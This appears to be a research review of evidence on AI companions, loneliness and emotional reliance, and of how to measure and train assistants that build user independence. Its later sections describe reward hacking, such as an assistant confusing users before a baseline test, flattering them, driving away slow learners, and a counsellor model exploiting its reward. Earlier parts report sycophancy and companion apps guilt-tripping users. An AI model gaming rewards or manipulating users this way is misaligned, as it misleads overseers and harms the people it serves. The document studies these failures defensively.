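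Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to support a person in return. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, thinks the chance to give something back may be what chatbots lack. Fisher reports in *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* that 33% of the students kept in touch with their partner after the trial, while 14% kept chatting with Sam.

### Does AI company displace human company?

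To find out, researchers would ideally give some people an AI companion, withhold it from others, and count how often each group saw friends over a year. The big trials so far have instead compared one kind of chatbot with another.

A team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly. No group went without a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

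In the trial's most worrying result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, so this is a correlation. Someone having a bad month may well talk to a chatbot for longer. The randomised comparisons produced small and mixed effects. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Even these comparisons don't fully isolate the effects of what people were assigned, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which itself depended on the assigned version (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text).

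Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. They found a direction, v, in a language model's internal activity that separates friend-like replies from formal ones. As the model wrote, they added a multiple of it:

steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × v

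At λ = 1, the model joked, claimed experiences of its own and expressed interest in the relationship, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The main trial assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for a month, during which they talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

People at first found the friend-like versions more engaging than the formal ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Even so, they felt sadder when conversations with the friend-like versions ended (by 6 points) and were keener to seek AI company in future (also by 6). The versions were assigned at random, so the chatbot's manner caused these differences. Attachment was strongest at a moderate setting of about 0.5. The researchers place the median model released in 2025 at 0.28.

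The friend-like versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or on their social health, a combined score for loneliness and social connection. The estimated effect on social health was 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10. A friendlier manner therefore did very little harm to people's social lives within a month, compared with a colder one. Kirk and colleagues have weaker evidence on whether either kind of chatbot was better than none, because the comparison group had a single conversation and wasn't randomly assigned.

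Both trials also involved too little use to displace much. Five to ten minutes on 21 occasions is at most three and a half hours in a month. If Mira talks to her assistant for an hour on four evenings a week, that adds up to about sixteen hours in four weeks.

### What surveys of heavier users add

Surveys can reach heavier users of AI companions, but they can't easily show whether companions make people lonely or whether people use them because they are already lonely. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Users who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the rest, and the gap was wider among those who disclosed more about themselves. Between people, self-disclosure usually goes with feeling better.

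The finding about disclosure is tentative because it depends on the 11.8% of users, about 133 people, who chose companionship as their main reason for using the app. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from users' own descriptions of their chatbots, a measure that covered 51% of users, disclosure made no reliable difference. They also acknowledge that people who already feel bad may both seek companionship and have more to confide. Some of the conversations that users shared were about suicidal thoughts or childhood trauma, and people having such conversations are unlikely to score well on a happiness questionnaire.

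Users with fewer friends were more likely to come for companionship. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes further than the paper, which found that the link between companionship and low well-being was about as strong in people with many friends as in people with few. For chatbot use in general, the results point the other way. People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, and the paper's regression implies that this link was stronger in people with small social networks (0.36, for someone one standard deviation below average) than in those with large ones (0.14). Zhang and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefit of having friends, but the figures are equally consistent with chatbots helping people with few friends the most.

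*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the end of the year spent less time with others in person (a link of about −0.17), and those who spent more time with others had higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplied together, these links imply a tiny difference by this route, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower for someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot engagement.

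Participants in that study reported their time with other people only at the end, so it can't show whether chatbots reduced that time or whether people who already spent little time with others turned to chatbots. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, mostly because others had left the recruitment website.

Repeated surveys can at least show which change tends to come first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. Their results suggest a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and later feel lonelier. But PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that when the researchers measured social connection instead, more chatbot use did not predict a later decline. Folk and Dunn call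 their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

It is plausible that AI company displaces human contact for heavy users, but this is unproven. The student trial is better evidence against relying on AI company to cure loneliness.

### Attachment without an addiction

De Freitas argues that people form attachments to AI companions in the sense psychologists use for a child and a parent or for two partners. An attached person stays close to the other, suffers when they are separated, turns to them for comfort, and gets from them the confidence to go out and do things. There is evidence that companion users do the first three. Replika users, for example, expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and the only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a pet.

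This evidence shows that some people feel attached, but it is weaker evidence that the bond works like one between people, because it relies heavily on self-reports from committed users. Addiction is a stronger claim than attachment. In the month-long trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a friend-like version instead of a formal one, one more would show this pattern. But they saw no severe harm on average, and they think the risk may be better described as crowding out healthier activities than as addiction.

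The fourth sign of attachment matters most here, because an assistant that gave Mira the confidence to go out would be leading her back to people. De Freitas calls the evidence for this sign the most tentative of the four. In the best example, students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt less lonely and more connected to their university than students who weren't given one. This is promising, but feeling connected to a university isn't the same as spending time with people.

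Companions can also draw on people's wish to look after others. If an app acts hurt when a user leaves, as several did in the audit of goodbyes, the user may keep talking because they are worried about it. A developer could also misuse Li's idea that lonely people need a chance to give support, by making the companion needy. Users would then give the app care that might have gone to a friend.

### Training the words

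OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to train their assistants to handle these conversations better. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond differently to signs of emotional reliance, which it defines as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It also added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In its automated test of difficult conversations, 97% of the updated model's replies met the company's standard, compared with 50% for the previous version.

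Anthropic's published work is more about advice than companionship. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude, though long counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship. People's messages became slightly more positive as conversations went on, but Anthropic had not studied whether such conversations led to dependence.

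Advice about other people is more common, and it can do more damage. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic grader found flattery in 9% of conversations in which people asked what they should do, but in 25% of those about relationships. For example, Claude might agree that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" someone after hearing only one side. It also gave in more often when people pushed back, which they did most often in conversations about relationships.

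Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models:

1. It wrote artificial conversations in which a user pressed Claude in the ways that had led to flattery.
2. Claude wrote two replies to each.
3. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the replies followed Anthropic's written principles.

Anthropic then tested the new models on real conversations, shared by users, in which earlier versions had flattered them. Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. The company had changed other things between the two models, so it doesn't credit the whole improvement to this training.

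Less flattery may well protect relationships. In Cheng's experiment, people who talked to a flattering model became less willing to repair a real conflict, so prompting users to consider the other person's view could plausibly help. But both companies grade what the assistant writes, so a reply that encourages Mira to see people passes whether or not she calls a colleague. Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing people afterwards.

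Suppose a grader gives full marks to two replies that encourage contact. Within a week, 5 in 100 users who saw the first reply get in touch with someone, compared with 15 in 100 who saw the second. Rewarding contact instead of wording would favour the second reply. Detecting the difference in contact reliably would take about 140 users per reply. If the figures were 10 and 12 in 100, it would take about 3,800, because many people would have made contact anyway and chance would hide a small effect. Grading the wording is far cheaper, which helps to explain why companies do it.

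### From practice to actual contact

An assistant can help someone reach other people by rehearsing a difficult conversation, teaching a social skill, or suggesting whom to contact and helping with the message. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 18% used AI companions to practise social interactions. But a third had also chosen a companion over a person for a conversation about something important, so the same product can help people practise talking to others and also take the place of those conversations.

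Both effects can occur in the same person. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) found both among 16 young adults with AI partners. Participants said they had learned to communicate better and had become clearer about how a partner should treat them. Some also came to expect more than a human partner could give and lost interest in looking for one. A companion that is always patient and available gives people little practice with someone who is tired, busy or annoyed with them.

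*Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) also reports mixed results. After people started using companions, their social media posts focused more on relationships but also contained more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 18 users described practicing social situations with a companion, but also relying on it too much and withdrawing from others.

Neither study counted how often people saw or spoke to anyone afterwards. A user could get good at asking an imaginary colleague to lunch and never ask a real one, much as the students with GPT Tutor did very well in practice but no better than other students in the exam. Rehearsal seems most likely to help when the user plans to speak to a particular person by a set date.

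The strongest result on actual contact comes from the student trial, where the useful intervention was introducing two people to each other. The students needed no training in social skills, and a third of them kept in touch without being asked. An assistant with many lonely users in one city could in principle offer introductions too, with their consent and precautions against predators. Zhang and colleagues make the more modest suggestion of an AI companion that joins conversations or shared activities with a user's partner, family or friends. A developer could test any of these approaches by randomly giving some users an assistant that only listens and others one that also helps them arrange to see someone, then comparing how much contact each group has with other people a few months later.

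### When a suggestion feels like rejection

When an assistant tells someone who has confided in it to talk to somebody else, that person may feel dismissed. The risk is greatest for people who have nobody else. They may have already tried their family, or have gone to the assistant because their family is the problem. Telling them to reach out to loved ones reminds them of what they lack. Anthropic found users who said they had turned to Claude because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so referring them to one doesn't help them either.

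Some evidence suggests that a sudden change in an assistant's manner hurts users. Chen and Hiniker describe conflict when safety restrictions interrupted a relationship with an AI companion. In the month-long trial, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Neither finding is about referral, but both suggest, like the reaction to GPT-5, that a colder assistant will hurt some of the people who rely on it most.

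Despite this objection, an assistant can stay warm while helping with a next step. Suppose Mira writes late one evening that the assistant is the only one she really talks to these days. A poor reply would be: "I'm an AI and can't replace human connection. Please consider reaching out to friends, family or a mental health professional." All of that is true, but it changes the subject from her evening to the assistant's limitations and leaves her without help in reaching out.

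A better reply would be: "That sounds lonely, especially after a move. You said Jonas at work asked about your weekend. Would you like to write him a message about lunch? We could do it now, or just talk about your day." Here the assistant responds to what she said, names someone who has already shown an interest, and suggests a small first step. She can also decline and keep talking. The assistant doesn't claim that it would miss her or that it will always be there.

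An automatic grader that checked only for encouragement to see other people might pass both replies. A stricter one could check whether the suggestion used what the user had said about their life, and whether the assistant kept listening after a refusal. It would still be judging wording, but its criteria would be closer to what a good friend does. Timing matters too. If Mira had just described a row with her sister, she might want to be heard before the assistant proposed a plan, and a suggestion about Jonas every evening would soon become nagging.

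Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some hope that users would accept an assistant like this. People found the formal versions as helpful as the friend-like ones, and liked them more as the month went on. But λ changed several features at once, including humour, simulated emotion and claims to have had personal experiences, so nobody knows which of them people became attached to. De Freitas would keep the attention and validation but remove the appeals to guilt and the pretended distress. That seems a sensible start, but it needs a trial that varies the features separately.

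Someone with no Jonas needs a smaller next step, such as a weekly class where nobody has to talk much, a message to an old friend, or a call to a helpline staffed by people. Some users will turn all of these down, perhaps for months. To judge whether a companion harms someone, Knox and colleagues compare it both with having no companion and with having a better-designed one. A housebound man who talks only to an app may be better off than he would be without it, but worse off than with an app that had helped him find a visitor. The assistant has no good reason to stop talking to him while it helps him look for one.

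## How would anyone measure that users need an assistant less?

Suppose Mira's assistant spends three months leaving the last step of each formula to her and suggesting lunch with Jonas, and her messages fall from 200 a month to 80. She may have learned to write formulas and made some friends. She may instead have given up on the nursing course and stopped asking about it, moved to a rival assistant that writes the whole formula for her, or grown tired of hearing about Jonas. The developer's logs would look much the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, someone has to find out how Mira manages without the assistant.

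### Taking the assistant away

A randomised withdrawal test measures this most directly. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. About half, chosen at random, gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest gave them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

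Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. A gap of that size would make a typical member of the 14-day group less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations). Some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an assistant. The groups showed no detectable difference in mood, general well-being or hours worked.

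These users were slightly less lonely without AI, so their need for it, measured by loneliness, was slightly negative. The result did not depend on how much time people spent on AI each day, which is another reason to distrust usage data. People with older accounts benefited more from stopping.

The effect on loneliness is small, and the true effect could be smaller. Zhao and colleagues chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, its statistically significant estimates tend to be too large. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. That may be why only 14% of the 14-day group had dropped out by the final survey, against 26% of the others, although adjusting for dropout gave similar estimates. Somewhat reassuringly, the gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the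 trial ended.

Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people who need an assistant most are the most likely to refuse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers (METR, 2026). A growing number of programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI.

Zhao and colleagues randomly chose which people lost their assistant, a design that shows how much people need the assistant they already have. To find out whether a particular assistant makes people more independent, researchers have to randomly assign which assistant each person gets and then take it away from everyone. Liu and colleagues used a simple version of this second design in their experiments with GPT-5.

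### Waiting for the assistant to come back

People can also get through a short period without an assistant by putting tasks off. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten students and workers in South Korea were asked to go without language models for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they wanted to use one. Several postponed or abandoned tasks. One stopped polishing the English in her emails to her professor. Another said she wouldn't have joined the study if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

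Some participants asked other people for help, though they worried about being a burden, and two found this help better than a language model's. Independence includes getting help from other people, so a test that required everyone to work alone would wrongly fail those who asked a colleague. Checking only whether participants got through the week would also be a mistake, because those who put everything off until Monday would pass. Researchers therefore need to set work that is due during the withdrawal, mark its quality, and let people ask each other for help on at least some of it.

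### Tests, questionnaires and accepted advice

A delayed test on new problems is easier to run, because people keep their assistants and give them up only for the test. The problems need to be new because someone can remember a copied answer without understanding it. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) uses part of this design in a field experiment. Participants learned about a topic for eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search, and took a knowledge test before and after. Another test some weeks later would show how much they had retained.

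Such a test shows what Mira can do, but not how much she relies on the assistant when nobody is testing her. She might be able to write difficult messages to her sister and still have the assistant write all of them. A test also can't grade her career decision or measure how many friends she has.

Researchers can at least use questionnaires to ask about those things, but the answers depend on how people see themselves. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had gone without AI for two weeks later reported using it much less than the comparison group did, but there was no reliable difference among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records. Confidence is no better as a guide to skill. The Turkish students, for example, overrated how much they had learned. A loneliness score can improve because someone has made friends or because an assistant comforts them every night. Asking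 how many people they spoke to that day helps to distinguish the two.

Researchers also have older measures of how far people follow a machine's advice, which Ibrahim and colleagues review. Agreement is how often a person's answer matches the advice, but the person may have thought the same anyway. The switch fraction avoids this by counting how often people drop their own first answer for the machine's. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

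weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Mira guesses that her training will cost $10,000, the assistant says $14,000, and she settles on $13,000. She moved $3,000 of the $4,000 toward the assistant's figure, so the weight is 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75. Whether she moved too far depends on whether the assistant was right, so researchers look at good and bad advice separately.

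These measures suit a single question with a known answer. In a long conversation, Mira may never form a first answer of her own, and she may accept part of a reply while another part changes how she sees the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing people's drafts with their final versions, planting errors to see who checks, and asking days or weeks later whether people achieved what they wanted. These methods would measure overreliance better, but mostly while people still have the assistant, so they may not show whether someone who catches every wrong formula can write a correct one alone.

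### Classifying conversations

A company can study far more people by running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over their conversations. For their January 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,499,397 conversations on Claude's consumer service from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from none to severe on seven scales. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates of severe cases:

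| What the classifier looked for | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| The user is in a vulnerable state | 1 in 300 |
| The user's identity is bound up with the assistant | 1 in 1,200 |
| The assistant may distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user hands over moral judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user relies on the assistant to function | 1 in 2,500 |
| The user treats the assistant as an authority over them | 1 in 3,900 |
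| The user hands over personal decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |

The instructions for rating reliance centre on the question "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" Someone who feels uneasy without the assistant but manages gets a mild rating, and someone who can't function gets a severe one. Long conversations, heavy technical use, role-play and requests for reassurance don't count by themselves. Affection for the assistant doesn't count either, because it has its own scale. Mira's evening chats would therefore get a rating of none unless she wrote something suggesting that she struggled without them.

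The method's main weakness is that the classifier's only input is what people type while the assistant is available. A user who has never had to go without it may not know whether they could. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so the rates are shares of conversations, not of people. One very dependent person might account for dozens of conversations in a week and mention the dependence in only one of them.

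The ratings are approximate. Claude's were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

Users approved of potentially harmful conversations more often than usual, but less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted on the assistant's moral judgements or sent messages it had written. These lower ratings are not quite independent evidence of harm, because the signs often included expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to rate it well. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

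Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The assistant may have become more harmful. The share could also have risen because models make fewer basic mistakes, so users send fewer complaints about them and everything else makes up more of the feedback.

### Grading single replies

Benchmarks are cheaper still because they don't need users. A developer sends a model a fixed set of messages and has another model grade the replies. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) identified user behaviours in 53 Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI companions, such as naming the assistant, using it as a therapist and preferring it to people. Language models then wrote 368 messages covering 31 of these behaviours, and four assistants answered each message once. The grader looked for traits that encourage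 companionship, such as flattery and attempts to prolong the chat, and traits that set boundaries, such as referring the user to other people.

All four assistants encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Kaffee and colleagues conclude that boundaries weaken as users become more vulnerable. That describes Claude better than OpenAI's o3-mini, which set more boundaries than Claude with vulnerable users, though Claude did better when users expressed love or friendship.

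*INTIMA* treats follow-up questions that go beyond the user's request as a way of retaining the user. The warm reply to Mira offered to help her write to Jonas, or just to talk about her day. It could lose marks for these offers, but would gain some for directing her to another person.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants with 969 opening messages, which are real ChatGPT users' messages or rewritten versions of them. It has 3,147 checks for nine kinds of behaviour, including flattery, hooks that keep people talking, and offering the assistant as a replacement for human relationships. The researchers published it in May 2026 and have since added models released in September. Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok-4.7 failed the fewest checks, at 13.8%, compared with 67.3% for a Grok model released 19 months earlier. GPT-6-Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed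 28.6%.

Huang and colleagues kept only messages that had already led at least one older model to commit a violation, so these aren't rates for ordinary conversations. The improvement also varied by behaviour. Averaged over all 26 models, the assistant offered itself as a replacement for human relationships in 63% of the checks for that behaviour.

An assistant's reply to an opening message is also only a limited guide to how it behaves in the rest of the conversation. Huang and colleagues tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, which they kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra remained the top two, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to eleventh.

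A good score shows that a model avoids hooks, which matters because hooks may keep people from leaving when they want to. It doesn't show that anyone became more independent, because nobody used the assistant in the test. A model that answered every message with "I'm an AI and can't help with that" would pass almost every check and teach its users nothing. Huang and colleagues describe a violation as a sign of risk, not of demonstrated harm, and their benchmark doesn't cover long-term use.

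### A trial of two assistants

Suppose a developer wants to compare its ordinary assistant, version A, with version B, which it has trained to build independence. It could recruit office workers like Mira who have recently moved to a new city, and run the trial like this:

1. Test everyone's spreadsheet skills without AI, and ask them every evening for a week how many people they spoke to.
2. Give each person version A or version B at random for three months.
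3. In the last week of those three months, set a spreadsheet task with the assistant on and repeat the evening questions.
4. Block all AI assistants for the next week. Set two new tasks due that week, one to do alone and one on which people may consult a colleague, and keep asking the evening questions.
5. Test everyone's skills without AI again three months later.

The researchers should pay both groups the same amount, and test people even if they have stopped using their assistant. If a third of version B's users leave because it annoys them, testing only those who stay could make version B look excellent.

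They also need the results with the assistant on. Suppose version A's users score 90 with it and 60 without it, and version B turns out in one of two ways:

| | With the assistant | Without it | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Version B, if it teaches well | 88 | 70 | 18 |
| Version B, if it is just less helpful | 75 | 60 | 15 |

The less helpful version reduces need the most, so the developer should judge version B mainly by the scores without the assistant. If those scores improve, the developer should then check how much the scores with the assistant fell, if at all.

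The number of people required depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations would mean that a typical user of version B did better than about 58% of version A's users. The standard formula for comparing two groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 392

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the trial's "power") of detecting a difference of 0.2 if there is one. So the trial needs about 390 people in each group at the end. If a fifth drop out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, each group has to start with 490. If people's scores on the test at the beginning have a correlation of 0.6 with their final scores, adjusting for the first score reduces the number needed at the end by 36%, from 390 to about 250.

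Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a difference of 0.1 would take nearly 1,600 people per group. Giving up AI altogether changed loneliness by only about 0.1, and the difference between two versions of an assistant may well be smaller. This trial could therefore produce a useful result about spreadsheets and still miss a real effect on loneliness. Contact with other people is a more promising outcome to measure, since it changed by nearly twice as much when people gave up AI.

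At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, $40 for a week without AI and $22.25 for the surveys, 980 participants would cost about $61,000. Time is a bigger obstacle, because a developer could replace the model before a three-month trial had finished. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 in April. A developer also can't wait three months for every reward in training. It could instead run occasional trials to check whether the versions that do well on a benchmark also leave people doing better alone.

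### Consent and privacy

An office worker who loses an assistant for a week loses some time and perhaps suffers some embarrassment. Researchers can explain this in advance and pay participants for it. Oh and colleagues also told their participants that they could quit whenever they liked. The loss is much more serious for someone who uses an assistant to get through bad nights, as the distress after Replika's sudden update suggests. A trial could exclude people in crisis, block the assistant only for work, or have a trained person on call. Each of these makes the trial safer, but the results won't apply to the people excluded, who may have the most to gain or lose.

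Outages can show how users cope without an assistant, so no one has to take it away on purpose. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT. If a developer had already assigned users at random to two versions of an assistant, such an outage would remove both at once. A short survey the next day could then compare how the two groups coped. An outage of a few hours is too short to reveal much about friendships, but it might show who panicked and who called a colleague.

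Measuring contact means collecting information about Mira's private life, and about Jonas, who never agreed to take part. Asking Mira how many people she saw, but not their names, avoids some of this. Sharma and colleagues protected users by having programs read and summarize the conversations, so no researcher saw the originals. But privacy restrictions also limited them to single conversations, which don't show how a person changes over a year.

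A list of users who are lonely and can't cope without an assistant would also be valuable to a company that wanted to keep them subscribed. It would be safer for a university to collect the answers and give the developer only the averages for each of the two versions, which are enough to choose between them.

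## How could such an objective be gamed?

A researcher can learn a good deal by measuring Mira's independence once to compare two assistants, but the measurement becomes less reliable when a developer trains an assistant on it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, if a hospital paid nurses for low temperature readings, they might take patients' temperatures just after a cold drink, and the readings would no longer be a good guide to fever.

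Machine learning researchers use the term "reward hacking" for a model exploiting flaws in its reward. *SimHack* (2026) uses the term this way. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training strengthens whatever behaviour happens to score well, including some that scores well for the wrong reasons.

### How to cheat each reward

Suppose the developer rewards Mira's assistant when she sends fewer messages. The assistant could earn the reward by teaching her to write formulas, but vague or cold replies would reduce her messages sooner.

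A reward for improvement avoids that, since a cold assistant teaches her nothing, but the assistant can raise this reward by lowering her starting score. If Mira scores 0.6 on the first test and 0.7 on the last, the reward is 0.1. If the assistant confuses her before the first test and she scores 0.4, the same final score gives a reward of 0.3. Macina and colleagues divided their tutor's gain by the room for improvement. With that formula, the trick would raise the reward from 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, doubling it instead of tripling it.

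An assistant rewarded for each change in a user's skill can't earn more by letting that skill drop and then restoring it. Wang and colleagues rewarded their drone coach this way, and the changes add up to the final skill minus the starting skill. A coach that let a learner fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and then brought them up to 0.7 would earn −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1, the same as for a steady rise from 0.6 to 0.7. Letting the skill drop increases the reward only if it happens before the first measurement, so the developer should test Mira before she starts using the assistant.

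If the reward is the final test score, the assistant can teach only what the test covers. It might drill Mira on the twenty formulas that usually come up, leaving her unable to cope when a supplier changes the layout of its invoices. The mathematics tutor used an even simpler method when only its student's score counted, which was to give away the solutions.

A developer would probably have to rely on Mira's own answers about her career decision and her loneliness. If the developer asks how confident she feels about deciding alone, the assistant can raise the score by telling her that her judgement is excellent. If the developer asks whether she has as much company as she wants, the score rises when she makes a friend, but also when she decides that she never needed many friends.

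An assistant can also raise its users' average gain without teaching them anything, by driving away those who improve slowly. Suppose half of its users would gain 15 points in three months whatever it did, and the other half would gain 2. The average gain is 8.5. If the assistant irritates the slower half until they leave, the average among the remaining users is 15.

### Contractors paid to make people independent

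Welfare-to-work contractors earn money when unemployed people find and keep jobs, so their business, unlike a subscription app's, depends on clients moving on. Researchers have long worried that contractors will game these contracts by "creaming", which means concentrating on the people who are easiest to place, and "parking", which means doing as little as possible for those who are hardest to place.

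*Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) describes how the British government tried to prevent creaming and parking in its Work Programme, which began in 2011. The government randomly assigned claimants to the two or three main contractors in each area. It also sorted claimants into nine groups and paid more for the harder groups. But the groups depended only on which benefit a person had been claiming, so a contractor earned the same for easy and hard cases within a group.

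The contractors made finer distinctions. One subcontractor described a traffic-light system in which staff saw "green" clients once or twice a week, while "red" ones might get a phone call once a month. The government's evaluation concluded from the available evidence that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking", despite the different payments. Some of the neglected clients may have had health problems or lived in areas without suitable jobs, which no contractor could have changed. Still, contractors could choose which clients to help, even though those clients had been allocated to them at random.

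Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, studied Dutch contracts from 2002 to 2005, as the government moved from partial to full payment by results. They found that contractors selected and parked clients more under full payment by results, mainly in smaller groups where the risk of not being paid was greater. More of the fairly employable clients found jobs, but the jobs didn't last longer. Clients with poor prospects were no more likely to find work.

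However, the gaming itself had little effect on the overall results, and Koning and Heinrich's review of earlier research found no strong evidence that social service providers routinely pick easy cases. Such incentives don't always ruin a programme, but in the Dutch case they increased the outcomes the contract counted among the people who needed them least.

Pass marks can distort how organisations treat the people they serve. Koning and Heinrich cite a study of Chicago schools, which neglected pupils far below or far above the required standard because extra teaching was unlikely to change whether they passed. They also describe American job-training providers who earned an award only if they met a minimum standard. These providers kept weak clients enrolled in bad years, and let more of them leave in good years, when they could have some failures and still meet the standard. A developer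 would encourage the same behaviour if it rewarded an assistant for each user who passed a set threshold for independence.

There is also evidence that people depress starting scores. MedPAC (2019), which advises the US Congress on Medicare, compared assessments of patients who went directly from one care provider to another. The first provider looks better if a patient leaves fairly independent, while the second can report more improvement if the patient arrives in a poor state. According to Skilled Nursing News' *MedPAC* (2019), 26% of patients who went from a nursing facility to a home health agency in 2017 scored at least two levels lower on arrival than they had on leaving, and only 1% scored two levels higher. Ordinary measurement error would produce similar percentages in both directions, though some patients may really cope less well at home.

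English schools had a comparable incentive. Infant schools teach children only up to the age of seven, so the assessment at that age is their final result. Primary schools keep pupils until eleven, so they use the same assessment as the starting point for measuring progress. FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) shows that the two kinds of school had similar scores while outside examiners marked the tests, but a wide gap opened after teachers took over the assessment in 2003. Primary schools were giving their pupils lower scores, which left more room to show progress later, and there was little sign that infant schools were inflating theirs.

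In Tes' *Are schools altering results*, a primary headteacher doubted that schools would lower scores on purpose, because inspectors would notice poor progress in the early years. The chair of the exams regulator thought the figures showed how hard it is to make a judgement without being influenced by how others will use it. If so, starting scores can fall without anyone deciding to cheat, and the same could happen when training AI assistants.

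### Gaming in recent training experiments

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to act as a counsellor. Its reward came from a second model that predicted which replies clinical psychologists would prefer. The reward rose throughout training, but the counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

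The trained counsellor had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. One such reply is harmless, but a patient who got one every time would reasonably wonder whether anyone was listening. Training over several turns with a simulated patient didn't prevent the problem, and neither did retraining the reward model on the habits the researchers had found.

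What did help was a set of penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, another language model read a sample of replies, looked for habits that were earning high rewards, and could add one to a list. A judge then checked each new reply against the list:

reward = predicted preference − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the reply)

With these penalties, the counsellor's benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. But the method can catch only problems that show in the text. The language model used to find bad habits cannot detect when a reply that reads well leaves a patient less able to cope alone.

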